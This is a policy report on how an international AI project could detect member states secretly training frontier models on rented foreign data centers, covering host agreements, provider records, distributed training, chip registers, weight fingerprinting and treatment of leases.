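Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of investment as a data center hub since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data center and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new American rule could, in a worst case, reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In that case, data centers would suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction would be postponed.

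Malaysia nevertheless told its operators to comply on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect. The trade minister was still seeking clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved projects once he had it, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies on the US blacklist.

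Malaysia already had its own rule requiring a permit for anyone who exports US-made high-performance AI chips or moves them through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates this requirement to July 2026, but the trade ministry announced it on 14 July 2025. The rule helps against smuggling but doesn't affect a foreign company that rents chips in Johor, because the chips stay in the country.

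The government now plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The count would include only chips under US export controls, so it would omit a cluster of Chinese processors. The trade ministry admitted that it had no details of data center operators' customers based in China. An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality. In colocation buildings, the landlord may not know who is using the computers either.

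A host country may know little about the computing done on its territory, as a current investigation in Malaysia shows. According to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026), Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center. In late November, Malaysian agencies were still checking the facts about the company.

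In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would finally receive the servers they supplied. Ministers said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law. A joint project could have providers ask customers in writing about frontier training. In a country with a similar law, a false answer might be fraud even if the training itself was legal.

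The Gulf states depend more openly on American approval. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). After that, they must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence unless they have become American companies, and the Bureau has not defined what that involves. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) reports that the UAE and eight other US partners promised in November 2026 to safeguard sensitive AI technology. A business-school professor quoted in the article thinks the UAE could compete by offering extremely safe data centres, so strict checks may attract some customers.

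It is hard for a host country to stay neutral in a war. In 2026 Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain. The speaker of Iran's parliament later told governments in the region to give no land, energy or money to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A host that inspected data centers for an American-led project might look like a participant in such a conflict. But it would also be in danger if it unknowingly let a foreign army train models on its soil, so it has its own reason to learn who its customers are.

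### Could a customer simply move?

Suppose C joins the project and its provider closes the account of A's company halfway through a run. The company can continue the run in another state, E, that has made no pledge. A saved copy of a trillion-parameter model, with everything needed to resume training, is about 14 terabytes and would take about three hours to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

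Finding 23,400 free chips in E would take much longer, because few countries outside the United States and China have clusters that large. This scarcity will offer less protection as more states build data centers. India expects its data center capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts to more than 12 by 2035, and the Saudi company Humain aims for more than six by 2034. Much of this capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs only about 33 megawatts.

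Members that control chip supplies could refuse to sell to E until it checks its large customers. Malaysia's quick response to the American rule suggests that this pressure works on governments that want more chips. It works less well when the machines are already installed. A state with 50,000 H100s could host seven or eight runs of 10^26 FLOP a year without importing anything. It could also turn to Chinese chips, although Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now.

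A host agreement would rely on E's consent instead. E would require its providers to identify large customers and to suspend one if the project showed good reason to suspect a breach. This would have to happen quickly, and shipping offers a precedent. Liberia, whose flag many foreign shipowners use, agreed with the United States in 2004 on a procedure for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging a request, the United States may board. An agreement on data centers could give E two days to object before the provider had to pause an account. A long notice period for termination, like Estonia's 24 months, would stop E from leaving as soon as a rich customer appeared.

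The project's members could also pay for the inspectors and give E a yearly fee for access. This would be cheap compared with the roughly $112 million it costs to rent the computing for a single run of 10^26 FLOP. They should not compensate E for each customer it turns away, because E would then profit from attracting suspicious ones. Payment probably would not persuade a government that shelters A's program for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did at Lipetsk.

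### The host's objection

A host state can reasonably ask why it should enforce a promise it never made. A chose to join the project and would share in its profits. C would lose rentals, take on extra paperwork and perhaps end up in a quarrel with A. Tan expects that customer checks in foreign data centers would make host countries lose revenue and relationships, and would extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. Malaysia's second finance minister promised to comply with whatever rules the relevant country sets. That shows how much Malaysia needs the chips, but it doesn't show that Malaysia agrees with the policy.

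The current American rules are also unequal, because they are easier on American companies in countries like Malaysia and do not cover data centers in the United States. A host state that had no part in writing such rules has good reason to resent them. It may also suspect that the real aim is to keep AI development in a few rich countries, particularly if the joint project refuses to share its models.

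The members could reply that a dangerous AI system would threaten C as much as anyone. That is a good reason for C to cooperate, but it doesn't give the members authority in C. They would have a stronger case if the same checks applied in their own data centers, if C's officials carried out the inspections under C's law, and if C had a vote on the rules and some access to what the project develops. The duty should also fall first on A, which made the promise.

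If C still refuses, the members can restrict A without C's cooperation. A could promise that its companies and agencies will rent or own large clusters only in member states and in states with a host agreement. C would keep its laws and its other customers. It would lose large orders from A, but every state may decide where its own nationals do business. A ministry training in secret would ignore the promise, but a leaked invoice for 20,000 chips in C would prove a breach even if nobody learned what the ministry had trained there.

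## Could a training run on foreign machines be detected?

An invoice for 20,000 chips lists the customer, the site and the hours, but not whether the customer trained a model or ran a finished one for millions of users. The other members need to know which, unless A has promised not to use C's data centers at all. The provider can often tell without opening the customer's files.

### What does the provider see?

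*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies already record about their customers and how regulators could use those records. The table summarizes its findings.

| Information | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
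| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, with some loss of speed |
| Activity inside each machine | Some did | Partly, with some loss of speed |
| Code and training data | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Billing records put a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days. These chips would perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. To pass a limit of 10^26, they would have to average 58 percent of that speed, and large runs often reach only 35 to 50 percent. A breach is therefore unlikely, but the bill can't rule it out, so the provider would also need to know how busy the chips were.

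Power and network data help distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model in sync. They exchange corrections to the model after each batch of data, which causes heavy, regular traffic between machines, and power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. During inference, small groups of chips run the finished model for different users. The groups exchange little data and are busiest when users are awake.

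Some legitimate work is harder to tell apart from training. A company that translates a library overnight keeps its chips as busy as a training run would, though with less traffic between them. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is a harder case. The model writes many answers to each problem, and software rewards the good ones. Writing the answers takes much of the computing and looks like serving users on the chips, so a provider could mistake a large part of such a run for inference.

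A customer can also disguise a run. It could send meaningless data between machines, vary the power draw or serve a real chatbot on a third of the cluster. Heim and colleagues expect most such tricks to slow the work down. A commercial developer would dislike paying for a fifth more chip-hours, but a defence ministry might accept the expense to keep the run secret.

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop ways to recognize very large training runs, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), still listed predicting a workload's efficiency and power use among the open research questions. A provider today could probably recognize an undisguised frontier run, but nobody has shown that it could reliably do so if the run were disguised.

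### Splitting a run among 43 data centers

A company can also split a training run among many providers so that each sees less of it. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, it would need about 43 sites, each with 757 H100s, just under the American threshold. The customer would not look unusual to any of the 43 operators. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025 would be enough for about 26,000 clusters of this size.

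The sites would have to keep their work consistent. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and combines its corrections with the other sites' after each batch. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, each site would send about 4 terabytes per batch, which takes 53 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the run had 200,000 batches, the sites would spend 20 years exchanging data.

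Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches before the sites average their results. If they averaged every eight hours, each site would send about 1,080 terabytes in 90 days. At an assumed price of $0.05 a gigabyte, the traffic for all 43 sites would cost $2.3 million, compared with about $141 million for the chips at $2 an hour each. The chips would be idle 11 percent of the time if training paused during each exchange. A newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues.

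The larger loss may be in model quality, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Streaming DiLoCo, quoted in Clark (2025), *Import AI 398*, expresses the hope that such methods will make worldwide training possible, and describes studying how they should scale with model size and the number of copies as critical. Keeping 43 copies of a trillion-parameter model in sync would go well beyond published experience.

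Public decentralized runs have been much smaller. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model refined by reinforcement learning on machines scattered around the world. The run started from a finished Alibaba model, so it skipped the largest stage of training. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26.

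These projects relied on contributors with ordinary internet connections. Google had already used its own fast network to train Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. A state that leased similar lines could split a run much more easily, but investigators could find the contracts and cables.

The American rule would count the 43 sites as one if they shared a workload, but someone would have to detect the sharing. Each operator would see a customer send a few terabytes of encrypted data every eight hours, which could be a backup. If a different shell company rented each site and all the traffic went through a relay, no operator would learn of the other 42. An office that received traffic records from all 43 sites might notice that the bursts came at the same times. But to find those sites, it would have to collect records from every cluster of about 750 chips, and nearly all of those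 clusters would be doing permitted work.

A company could split the run among three sites instead. That would be much easier to manage, but each site would need more than 10,000 chips, and the providers would have good reason to ask questions about an order of that size.

### Checks on chips and buildings

Governments could also look for a hidden run without relying on the provider. A chip register would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The register would connect A to 20,000 chips in C if A's telephone company owned them, but if A's ministry rented the same chips from a provider based in D, it would list only the provider as their owner.

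A register entry can also go out of date quickly. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report, based on unnamed sources, that server companies inspected Blackwell chips in data centers outside China, and that the chips were then dismantled and shipped to DeepSeek in China. If the report is correct, a register based on that inspection would soon have been wrong about where the chips were.

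Location verification is meant to show where a chip is. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. The method is imprecise near borders. Data centers in Singapore and Johor may be only 40 kilometres apart, a round trip of 0.4 milliseconds.

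Even a perfect location check would not detect the breach when the compute is rented, because the chip is in C, where the provider says it is, while the engineers use it from A.

Southeast Asian providers must now join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to become official cloud partners or keep that status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Nvidia first offered this kind of software in late 2025 as an option for operators who wanted to monitor their chips' power use, activity and condition.

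Readings of chip activity could help distinguish training from inference, but they would not show who was renting the chips. Nvidia has a conflict of interest, since it sells chips to the data centers it would be monitoring. A provider that already has enough chips could leave the system by giving up its partner status, though it might then have more trouble buying chips.

Site visits have a similar weakness. A visitor can count the chips in the racks and check their serial numbers, but the person using them may be in another country. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed's data centers because Nvidia officials had visited them.

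Satellite images and power data are most useful for finding undeclared data centers. It is hard to hide the cooling equipment and power connection of a cluster that draws 33 megawatts. But one of the 43 small clusters would need only about one megawatt and could occupy a corner of a much larger hall. A declared building in C also looks the same from above whoever rents it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

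### Checks on people and money

Payments lead to the customer more directly. A bank or auditor in A might notice $112 million going to a cloud company through a new subsidiary. Payments for the 43-site version would be less conspicuous, because each provider would receive only about $3.3 million. A could also hide the payment by buying shares in the provider or using cloud credits that another company had earned.

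Employees can reveal what the chips were for. If 100 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 percent. The real chance could be much lower, since colleagues who share an employer, a security clearance and a fear of prison don't decide independently. Baker and colleagues propose a confidential channel, limited to breaches of the agreement, so that staff can report a run without publishing their employer's secrets. They also suggest interviews, so inspectors could compare what different engineers say about the same work.

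Intelligence agencies may learn about a run even if no one volunteers information, but other governments can't easily check their claims. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but declined to explain how the government knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). If the United States made a similar claim against A, the other members would have to decide whether to trust it.

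Public sources are easier to check but usually less specific. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found that job advertisements can show which chips a company is using or considering, but not how many it has. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and found that developers disclosed few details about the hardware used to train them.

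If C consents to an inspection, inspectors can combine these clues with the provider's records. They could compare the racks with the chip register, copy the usage logs and ask staff which customers had reserved whole halls. If the run has ended, they depend on whatever logs the provider has kept. Even complete logs may identify only the small company in B.

### Traces in the finished model

A published model can contain evidence of the chips on which its training began. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of publicly downloadable model weights. He concluded that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

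The method relies on how training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among parallel workers, and the count depends on how many processing units the chip has. The H100 has 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats an example from the report. If 48 workers share the job of filling in the model's starting weights, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on different chips. Training later changes most of these numbers, but some survive, for example in weights reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

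DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. He then tested two of the matches on physical chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the other eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the report. An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that DePue tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

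This is strong evidence about the chips that created the starting values. A search through trillions of combinations will produce some false matches. DePue calculated that the strongest false match should reach about 8 sigma, while his strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result exceeds random variation. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

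AMD chips could also explain the layouts in five of the six models. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and DePue showed that it can create the same layouts if an operator leaves only 148 or 152 of them active. He ruled this out for the sixth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by examining 377 values for which Nvidia and AMD chips produce different results. The model matched Nvidia on 363 and AMD on none. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five, because a developer would have had to limit its chips in this unusual way.

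The evidence about the training itself is weaker. A developer can create the starting values on one type of chip and train on another. A later model can also inherit the starting values of an earlier one. Kimi K3.1-Pro, for example, has the same seed as K3 and may be a refined version of it. The weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether the developer rented them.

DePue's estimates of the number of chips are also uncertain, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that his group is not confident in them. His report's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, while the Russian account gives 4,500. For the five separate training runs, the report's best estimates add up to 6,600 to 9,250 chips, compared with about 12,000 in the Russian account. At 35 percent of their rated speed, as the report assumes,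 3,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. Even if DePue is right about the hardware, the central estimates put all five runs below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, though above the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose.

The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*, Nvidia had earlier called reports of chip smuggling "far-fetched", but not in reply to DePue. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he hasn't named them. No outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips as of mid-November, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report.

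These traces would help enforce a pledge most if combined with a chip register. If the register showed no Blackwell chips in A and a company there released a model whose training began on one, the company must have used chips abroad or undeclared chips at home. But the company could remove the traces by resetting the surviving values before publication. The American official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to do something like this, yet DePue found clear traces in V4-Flash. He found none in the later V4.1-Flash. If a ministry kept its model secret, investigators would have no weights to examine.

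### Which checks are ready to use?

Baker and colleagues draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six sets of checks that could back one another up. They focus on uses of thousands of chips for several months, the scale of a frontier run. The right-hand column of the table follows their assessment.

| Check | What it could show about a run in C | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
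| Security features inside chips | Which code, model and data the chips used | Partly available, but open to evasion |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matched the customer's declaration | Needs development |
| Power and other sensors, with partial reruns | Whether declared work explains all the computing | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programs | Who ordered the run and why | Could start now |
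| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts of the work | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Potentially all of these | In use, but hard for others to verify |

In the third check, the customer declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun samples of them on a small trusted cluster to see whether the results match. Sensors in the data center estimate the total amount of computing done. If the declared jobs account for only 70 percent of it, the customer has to explain the rest.

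Small measurement errors can hide a large run. A data center with 234,000 H100s running at half their rated speed performs 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If sensors covering the whole data center are accurate to within 10 percent, the margin of error is as large as a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would have to measure each large customer's machines separately, and they would need the provider's help to identify those machines.

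Security features inside chips could record what each chip did, making such estimates unnecessary. But the members would have to trust the company that designed the chip, and they might need to replace older chips that lack secure hardware. The traffic readers could go into existing data centers, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. Baker and colleagues think researchers can plausibly solve these problems, but they expect the technical checks to remain open to evasion until much of that work is done.

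For now, members of a joint project would have to combine billing records, payments and information from people to detect a training run on foreign machines. These sources can expose an ordinary company that rents chips under its own name and tells dozens of employees why. They are much less reliable against a government that chooses a few trusted engineers and pays through a shell company.

### A missed run and a false alarm

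Suppose A's ministry funds a company in B that rents 9,000 B200s in C for 150 days. The company says it is running a translation service, and it does run a small one, but it uses the remaining chips to train a model. At 40 percent of their rated speed overall, the 9,000 chips perform just over 10^26 FLOP in total. If the translation service uses 2 percent of that, the training run is still above the limit.

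Each check gives an accurate reading, but none reveals A's breach. The chip register lists the provider as the owner, and a location check places the chips in C. Satellite images show a building that C declared years ago. The provider notices heavy traffic between machines but accepts the explanation that a large translation model has to run on many chips at once. The ten engineers who know the truth keep quiet. The ministry never publishes the weights, so forensic analysis is impossible.

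In the opposite case, a university laboratory in A publishes a model that it trained at home, entirely on its declared H100s, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit. A student had created the model's starting values on a single GB200 server rented in C for an afternoon. An outside researcher finds the fingerprint of a GB200 in the weights. The register lists no such chips in A, and a newspaper wrongly reports that A has secretly trained a frontier model abroad.

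To clear itself, the laboratory could provide the rental bill and the copies of the model it saved during training. Inspectors could load one copy onto H100s, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would also need records of the laboratory's total computing, because a match would not rule out a second, hidden run elsewhere.

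## What should a state declare and accept before it is admitted?

Inspectors could look for a hidden training run much more easily if they knew which machines A's companies and agencies use abroad. The joint project has its best chance of getting that information while A is still seeking admission. However, most published proposals focus on training in the members' own countries.

### What the proposals say about compute abroad

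Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that proposals for joint projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project. The proposals differ in how members would prevent such development elsewhere.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving one highly secure facility a monopoly on training above a limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Signatories would order cloud providers to prevent larger runs "within their national jurisdictions" and would check one another's enforcement. If C had not signed, its providers would not be bound by such an order, and A's company could rent from them. The paper leaves open which laws would enforce the ban. It suggests export controls against countries that stay out or break the rules, but these would only limit C's future chip purchases,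 and C could still use the chips it already has.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes a club of states instead of a joint project. Members would let companies keep developing frontier AI but would hold any system "developed or deployed within their jurisdiction" to common safety standards, and would monitor the largest cloud customers there. A would therefore have to check a model trained in C once somebody deployed it in A, but by then the training would be over. O'Keefe suggests limiting non-members' cloud computing but does not address what members' companies rent or own outside the club.

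The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) comes closer to covering such a company. A government would oversee frontier systems trained on its territory or by companies headquartered there. American companies would also report large foreign cloud jobs on data centers they own. These reports would cover A's company if it rented from an American provider, but not if the provider and its machines belonged to C. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

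Forethought's draft treaty does not cover compute that members rent or own elsewhere. It rewards non-members that have "verifiably not themselves tried" to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission. C could pass that test while hosting A's run, since C would have trained nothing. None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues has a clause on foreign leases, part-owned affiliates or agreements with host states outside the treaty. An entry package for A can borrow from these drafts but needs some new provisions.

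### Five conditions of entry

A would first declare all the large compute that its companies and agencies use. Scher and colleagues would have each party file a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Neither this register nor the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would list who rents the chips, so A would also have to declare rental contracts. For each large foreign lease, it would give the provider, the site, the chips, the dates, any right to renew and the purpose. It would also declare any foreign company with large clusters if A's nationals hold at least a quarter of the company's shares, and the cloud accounts of ministries, armed forces and state-funded institutes.

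These additions and their timing are inferences from gaps in the drafts. A should file before admission because 23,400 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within 120 days, with 20 days to spare. The declaration could omit companies whose foreign clusters total fewer than about 1,600 H100s, the threshold implied by Scher and colleagues' reasoning for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

A would also need a law that binds its companies. The United States passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, as Scher and colleagues point out, but only after it had ratified the treaty. A should pass its law before it joins, so that no company can start a run without penalty while A is a member without a law. The law would hold a parent company responsible for frontier training by any subsidiary it controls, in any country. A parent with only a minority stake in an affiliate would have to report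 the affiliate's large clusters and withhold money, chips and engineers from a forbidden run. Belfield's headquarters rule supports regulating the parent, but the separate duties for subsidiaries and affiliates are this report's inference.

A new statute would be safer than relying on powers a government already has. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers whether the US president could in effect ban frontier runs outside a government project by using the Defense Production Act to monopolize the necessary computing. Experts disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Act would be an even weaker basis for controlling a lease in C.

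Providers abroad may have promised their customers confidentiality, so A's law should require every company and agency with a large foreign lease to sign a standing consent that lets the provider give the project billing records, chip counts, and power and network data. The consent would not cover code, training data or users' messages. This condition is also an inference. The draft by Scher and colleagues would override confidentiality for a different purpose, by voiding any contract term that stops a whistleblower from reporting a breach.

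Under the same draft, parties update their registers at least every 90 days. A company could lease 40,000 H100s the day after an update, finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 59 days and return the chips a month before the next update. The draft requires 14 days' notice before chips move, but renting chips doesn't move them. A's companies should therefore give 14 days' notice before they gain access to a large foreign cluster, and again before they enlarge or renew a lease, sublet the chips or switch them from running models to training. The notice period comes from Scher and colleagues, but extending it to leases is an inference.

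A customer's consent does not override C's law or let inspectors into C, so the project also needs a host agreement where A's companies have large clusters. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but C has not signed their treaty. In discussing Taiwan's chip factories, they note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It is an inference from this precedent that a similar agreement could cover rented compute. If C refused one, A's companies would have to rent elsewhere.

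O'Keefe warns that a state might accept shared compute or model weights and then abandon the agreement, so the project could admit A in two stages. A would get its vote and its share of profits once it had filed the declaration and passed the law. It would receive weights and training methods only after inspectors had checked its large foreign sites.

### An entrant with 150,000 chips

Suppose A's companies own 100,000 H100s at home and rent 40,000 in C. One of these companies also owns 40 percent of a company in B that has 10,000 more. Another company from A rents 8,000 in state E through a nominee, without A's government knowing. The times in the table are for chips training at half their rated speed.

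| Chips | Number | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Home-only declaration | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in A | 100,000 | 23 days | Listed | Listed |
| Lease in C | 40,000 | 59 days | Missing | Listed |
| Affiliate in B | 10,000 | 234 days | Missing | Listed |
| Nominee's lease in E | 8,000 | 293 days | Missing | Missing |

A declaration that covered only chips at home would be accurate but would omit the 50,000 chips in B and C. Together, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 47 days, or nearly eight runs of that size a year.

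The full declaration should include all 10,000 of the affiliate's chips. If A listed only its 40 percent share, 4,000 chips, the other members would think a training run in B needed 19 months, when the affiliate could finish one in less than eight. The type of chip matters just as much. If the 40,000 chips in C were B200s, they would have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and A would have as much computing power there as at home.

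Inspectors could compare the declaration with the company's accounts. At $2 an hour each, 40,000 H100s cost $701 million a year to rent. If the company had paid its providers $900 million, it would have to explain the other $199 million, enough to rent about 11,000 more chips for a year.

This comparison would not reveal the lease in E if the nominee paid with money from outside the declared companies. A's declaration would then cover 95 percent of the chips but omit enough to complete a forbidden run in under ten months. The declaration would also miss an independent start-up that a ministry had secretly paid to train a model. The project would still have to check the stated purpose of the listed chips against usage records.

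### Leases that began before the pledge

A's company may have signed its contract for the 40,000 chips in C years before A applied to join. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. If A's company has four years left on a similar lease, it still owes $2.8 billion.

A could order the company to end the lease. The provider would demand compensation, but could rent the chips to someone else. If the new customer paid 30 percent less, the provider would lose about $840 million. The company would normally owe this money unless its contract excused it when the law changed. The company might then ask A's government to pay. Scher and colleagues note that the US government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public purposes, though courts might not apply this to a foreign lease. Ending the lease also would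 not restrict the next customer, who could come from a country that has made no pledge.

A could instead let the company keep the chips but allow it only to run finished models. Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing this limit with connections between chips that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large-scale training. The company would pay full rent for a less useful cluster, and either it or A would have to pay the provider for the rewiring. Without a technical limit, someone would have to keep monitoring how the chips are used, because a company can move computing from inference to training. DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read since mid-November because it was making such a move, according to people quoted by Hindustan Times.

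Inspection would cost much less. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the project could station its own inspectors in C. Ten inspectors at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, less than half a percent of the rent. A should pay, since its company created the need for them. But both C and the provider would have to agree.

If A let the lease expire, nobody would owe anything extra. The other members would bear the risk, because the cluster could complete about 25 runs of 10^26 FLOP in the remaining four years.

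| Treatment of the lease | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End it now | The company, or A if it compensates the company: about $840 million if the provider finds a new customer, up to $2.8 billion if not | The next customer trains a frontier model |
| Cap its use | The company, through full rent for less useful chips, plus the cost of rewiring | The company trains anyway if the cap is only a promise |
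| Open it to inspection | A: about $3 million a year | C or the provider refuses |
| Let it expire | Nobody directly | The company trains for four more years |

For most leases, the sensible course is to ban frontier training, require inspection, and forbid renewal unless a host agreement is in force. A would have to end the lease if C or the provider refused inspection. The project should also set the day A applies as the cut-off for counting a lease as old. Otherwise, A's companies could sign seven-year leases during the negotiations and claim the treatment meant for old ones. None of the proposals described above contains such rules for leases, so this arrangement is an inference.

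### What happens after a breach?

Some breaches will be clerical. If A's company forgets to report that it has enlarged a lease, A should correct the declaration and provide the usage records, with no further penalty for a first mistake. Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to explain. 40,000 H100s perform 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in five days, less than a tenth of the limit, so a company would gain little by delaying its answer unless its run was almost complete.

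If the explanation is inadequate, the provider should pause the account while inspectors examine the records. If A's government knew about a forbidden run or blocks the inspection, the members should suspend A's vote, its profits and its access to new models and chips. Suspension is better than immediate expulsion because A would still be bound by the pledge and have a reason to repair the damage. To regain its benefits, A would have to stop the run, surrender the model and open its other leases to inspection. Since nobody can prove that A has deleted every copy of the model, the project might withhold its newest training methods for longer. These steps are an inference, though the penalties resemble those in existing proposals.

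Some proposals go further. O'Keefe would let the club expel states that break its rules and cut them off from frontier hardware and software. Forethought would bar countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. Scher and colleagues allow sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware. A strike would be a bad response to a training run on rented computing, because it would destroy machines on C's territory that belong to a company from D, when the provider could close the account instead.

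Powerful members might also escape punishment. In Forethought's design, enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could block any penalty against itself. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. A joint project could automatically suspend a member once inspectors confirm a breach, unless the other members vote to lift the suspension. The United States would probably resist this, and a project that depends on American chips and money might have to concede.

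An honest government may also face a company that ignores it. Suppose the company with 40,000 chips in C starts a forbidden run and A finds out on day 20, when a third of the computing is done. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A must report the run and halt it. A can't switch off machines in C, but it can freeze the company's rent payments of $1.9 million a day, order its directors to stop the run and ask C to have its account suspended under the host agreement.

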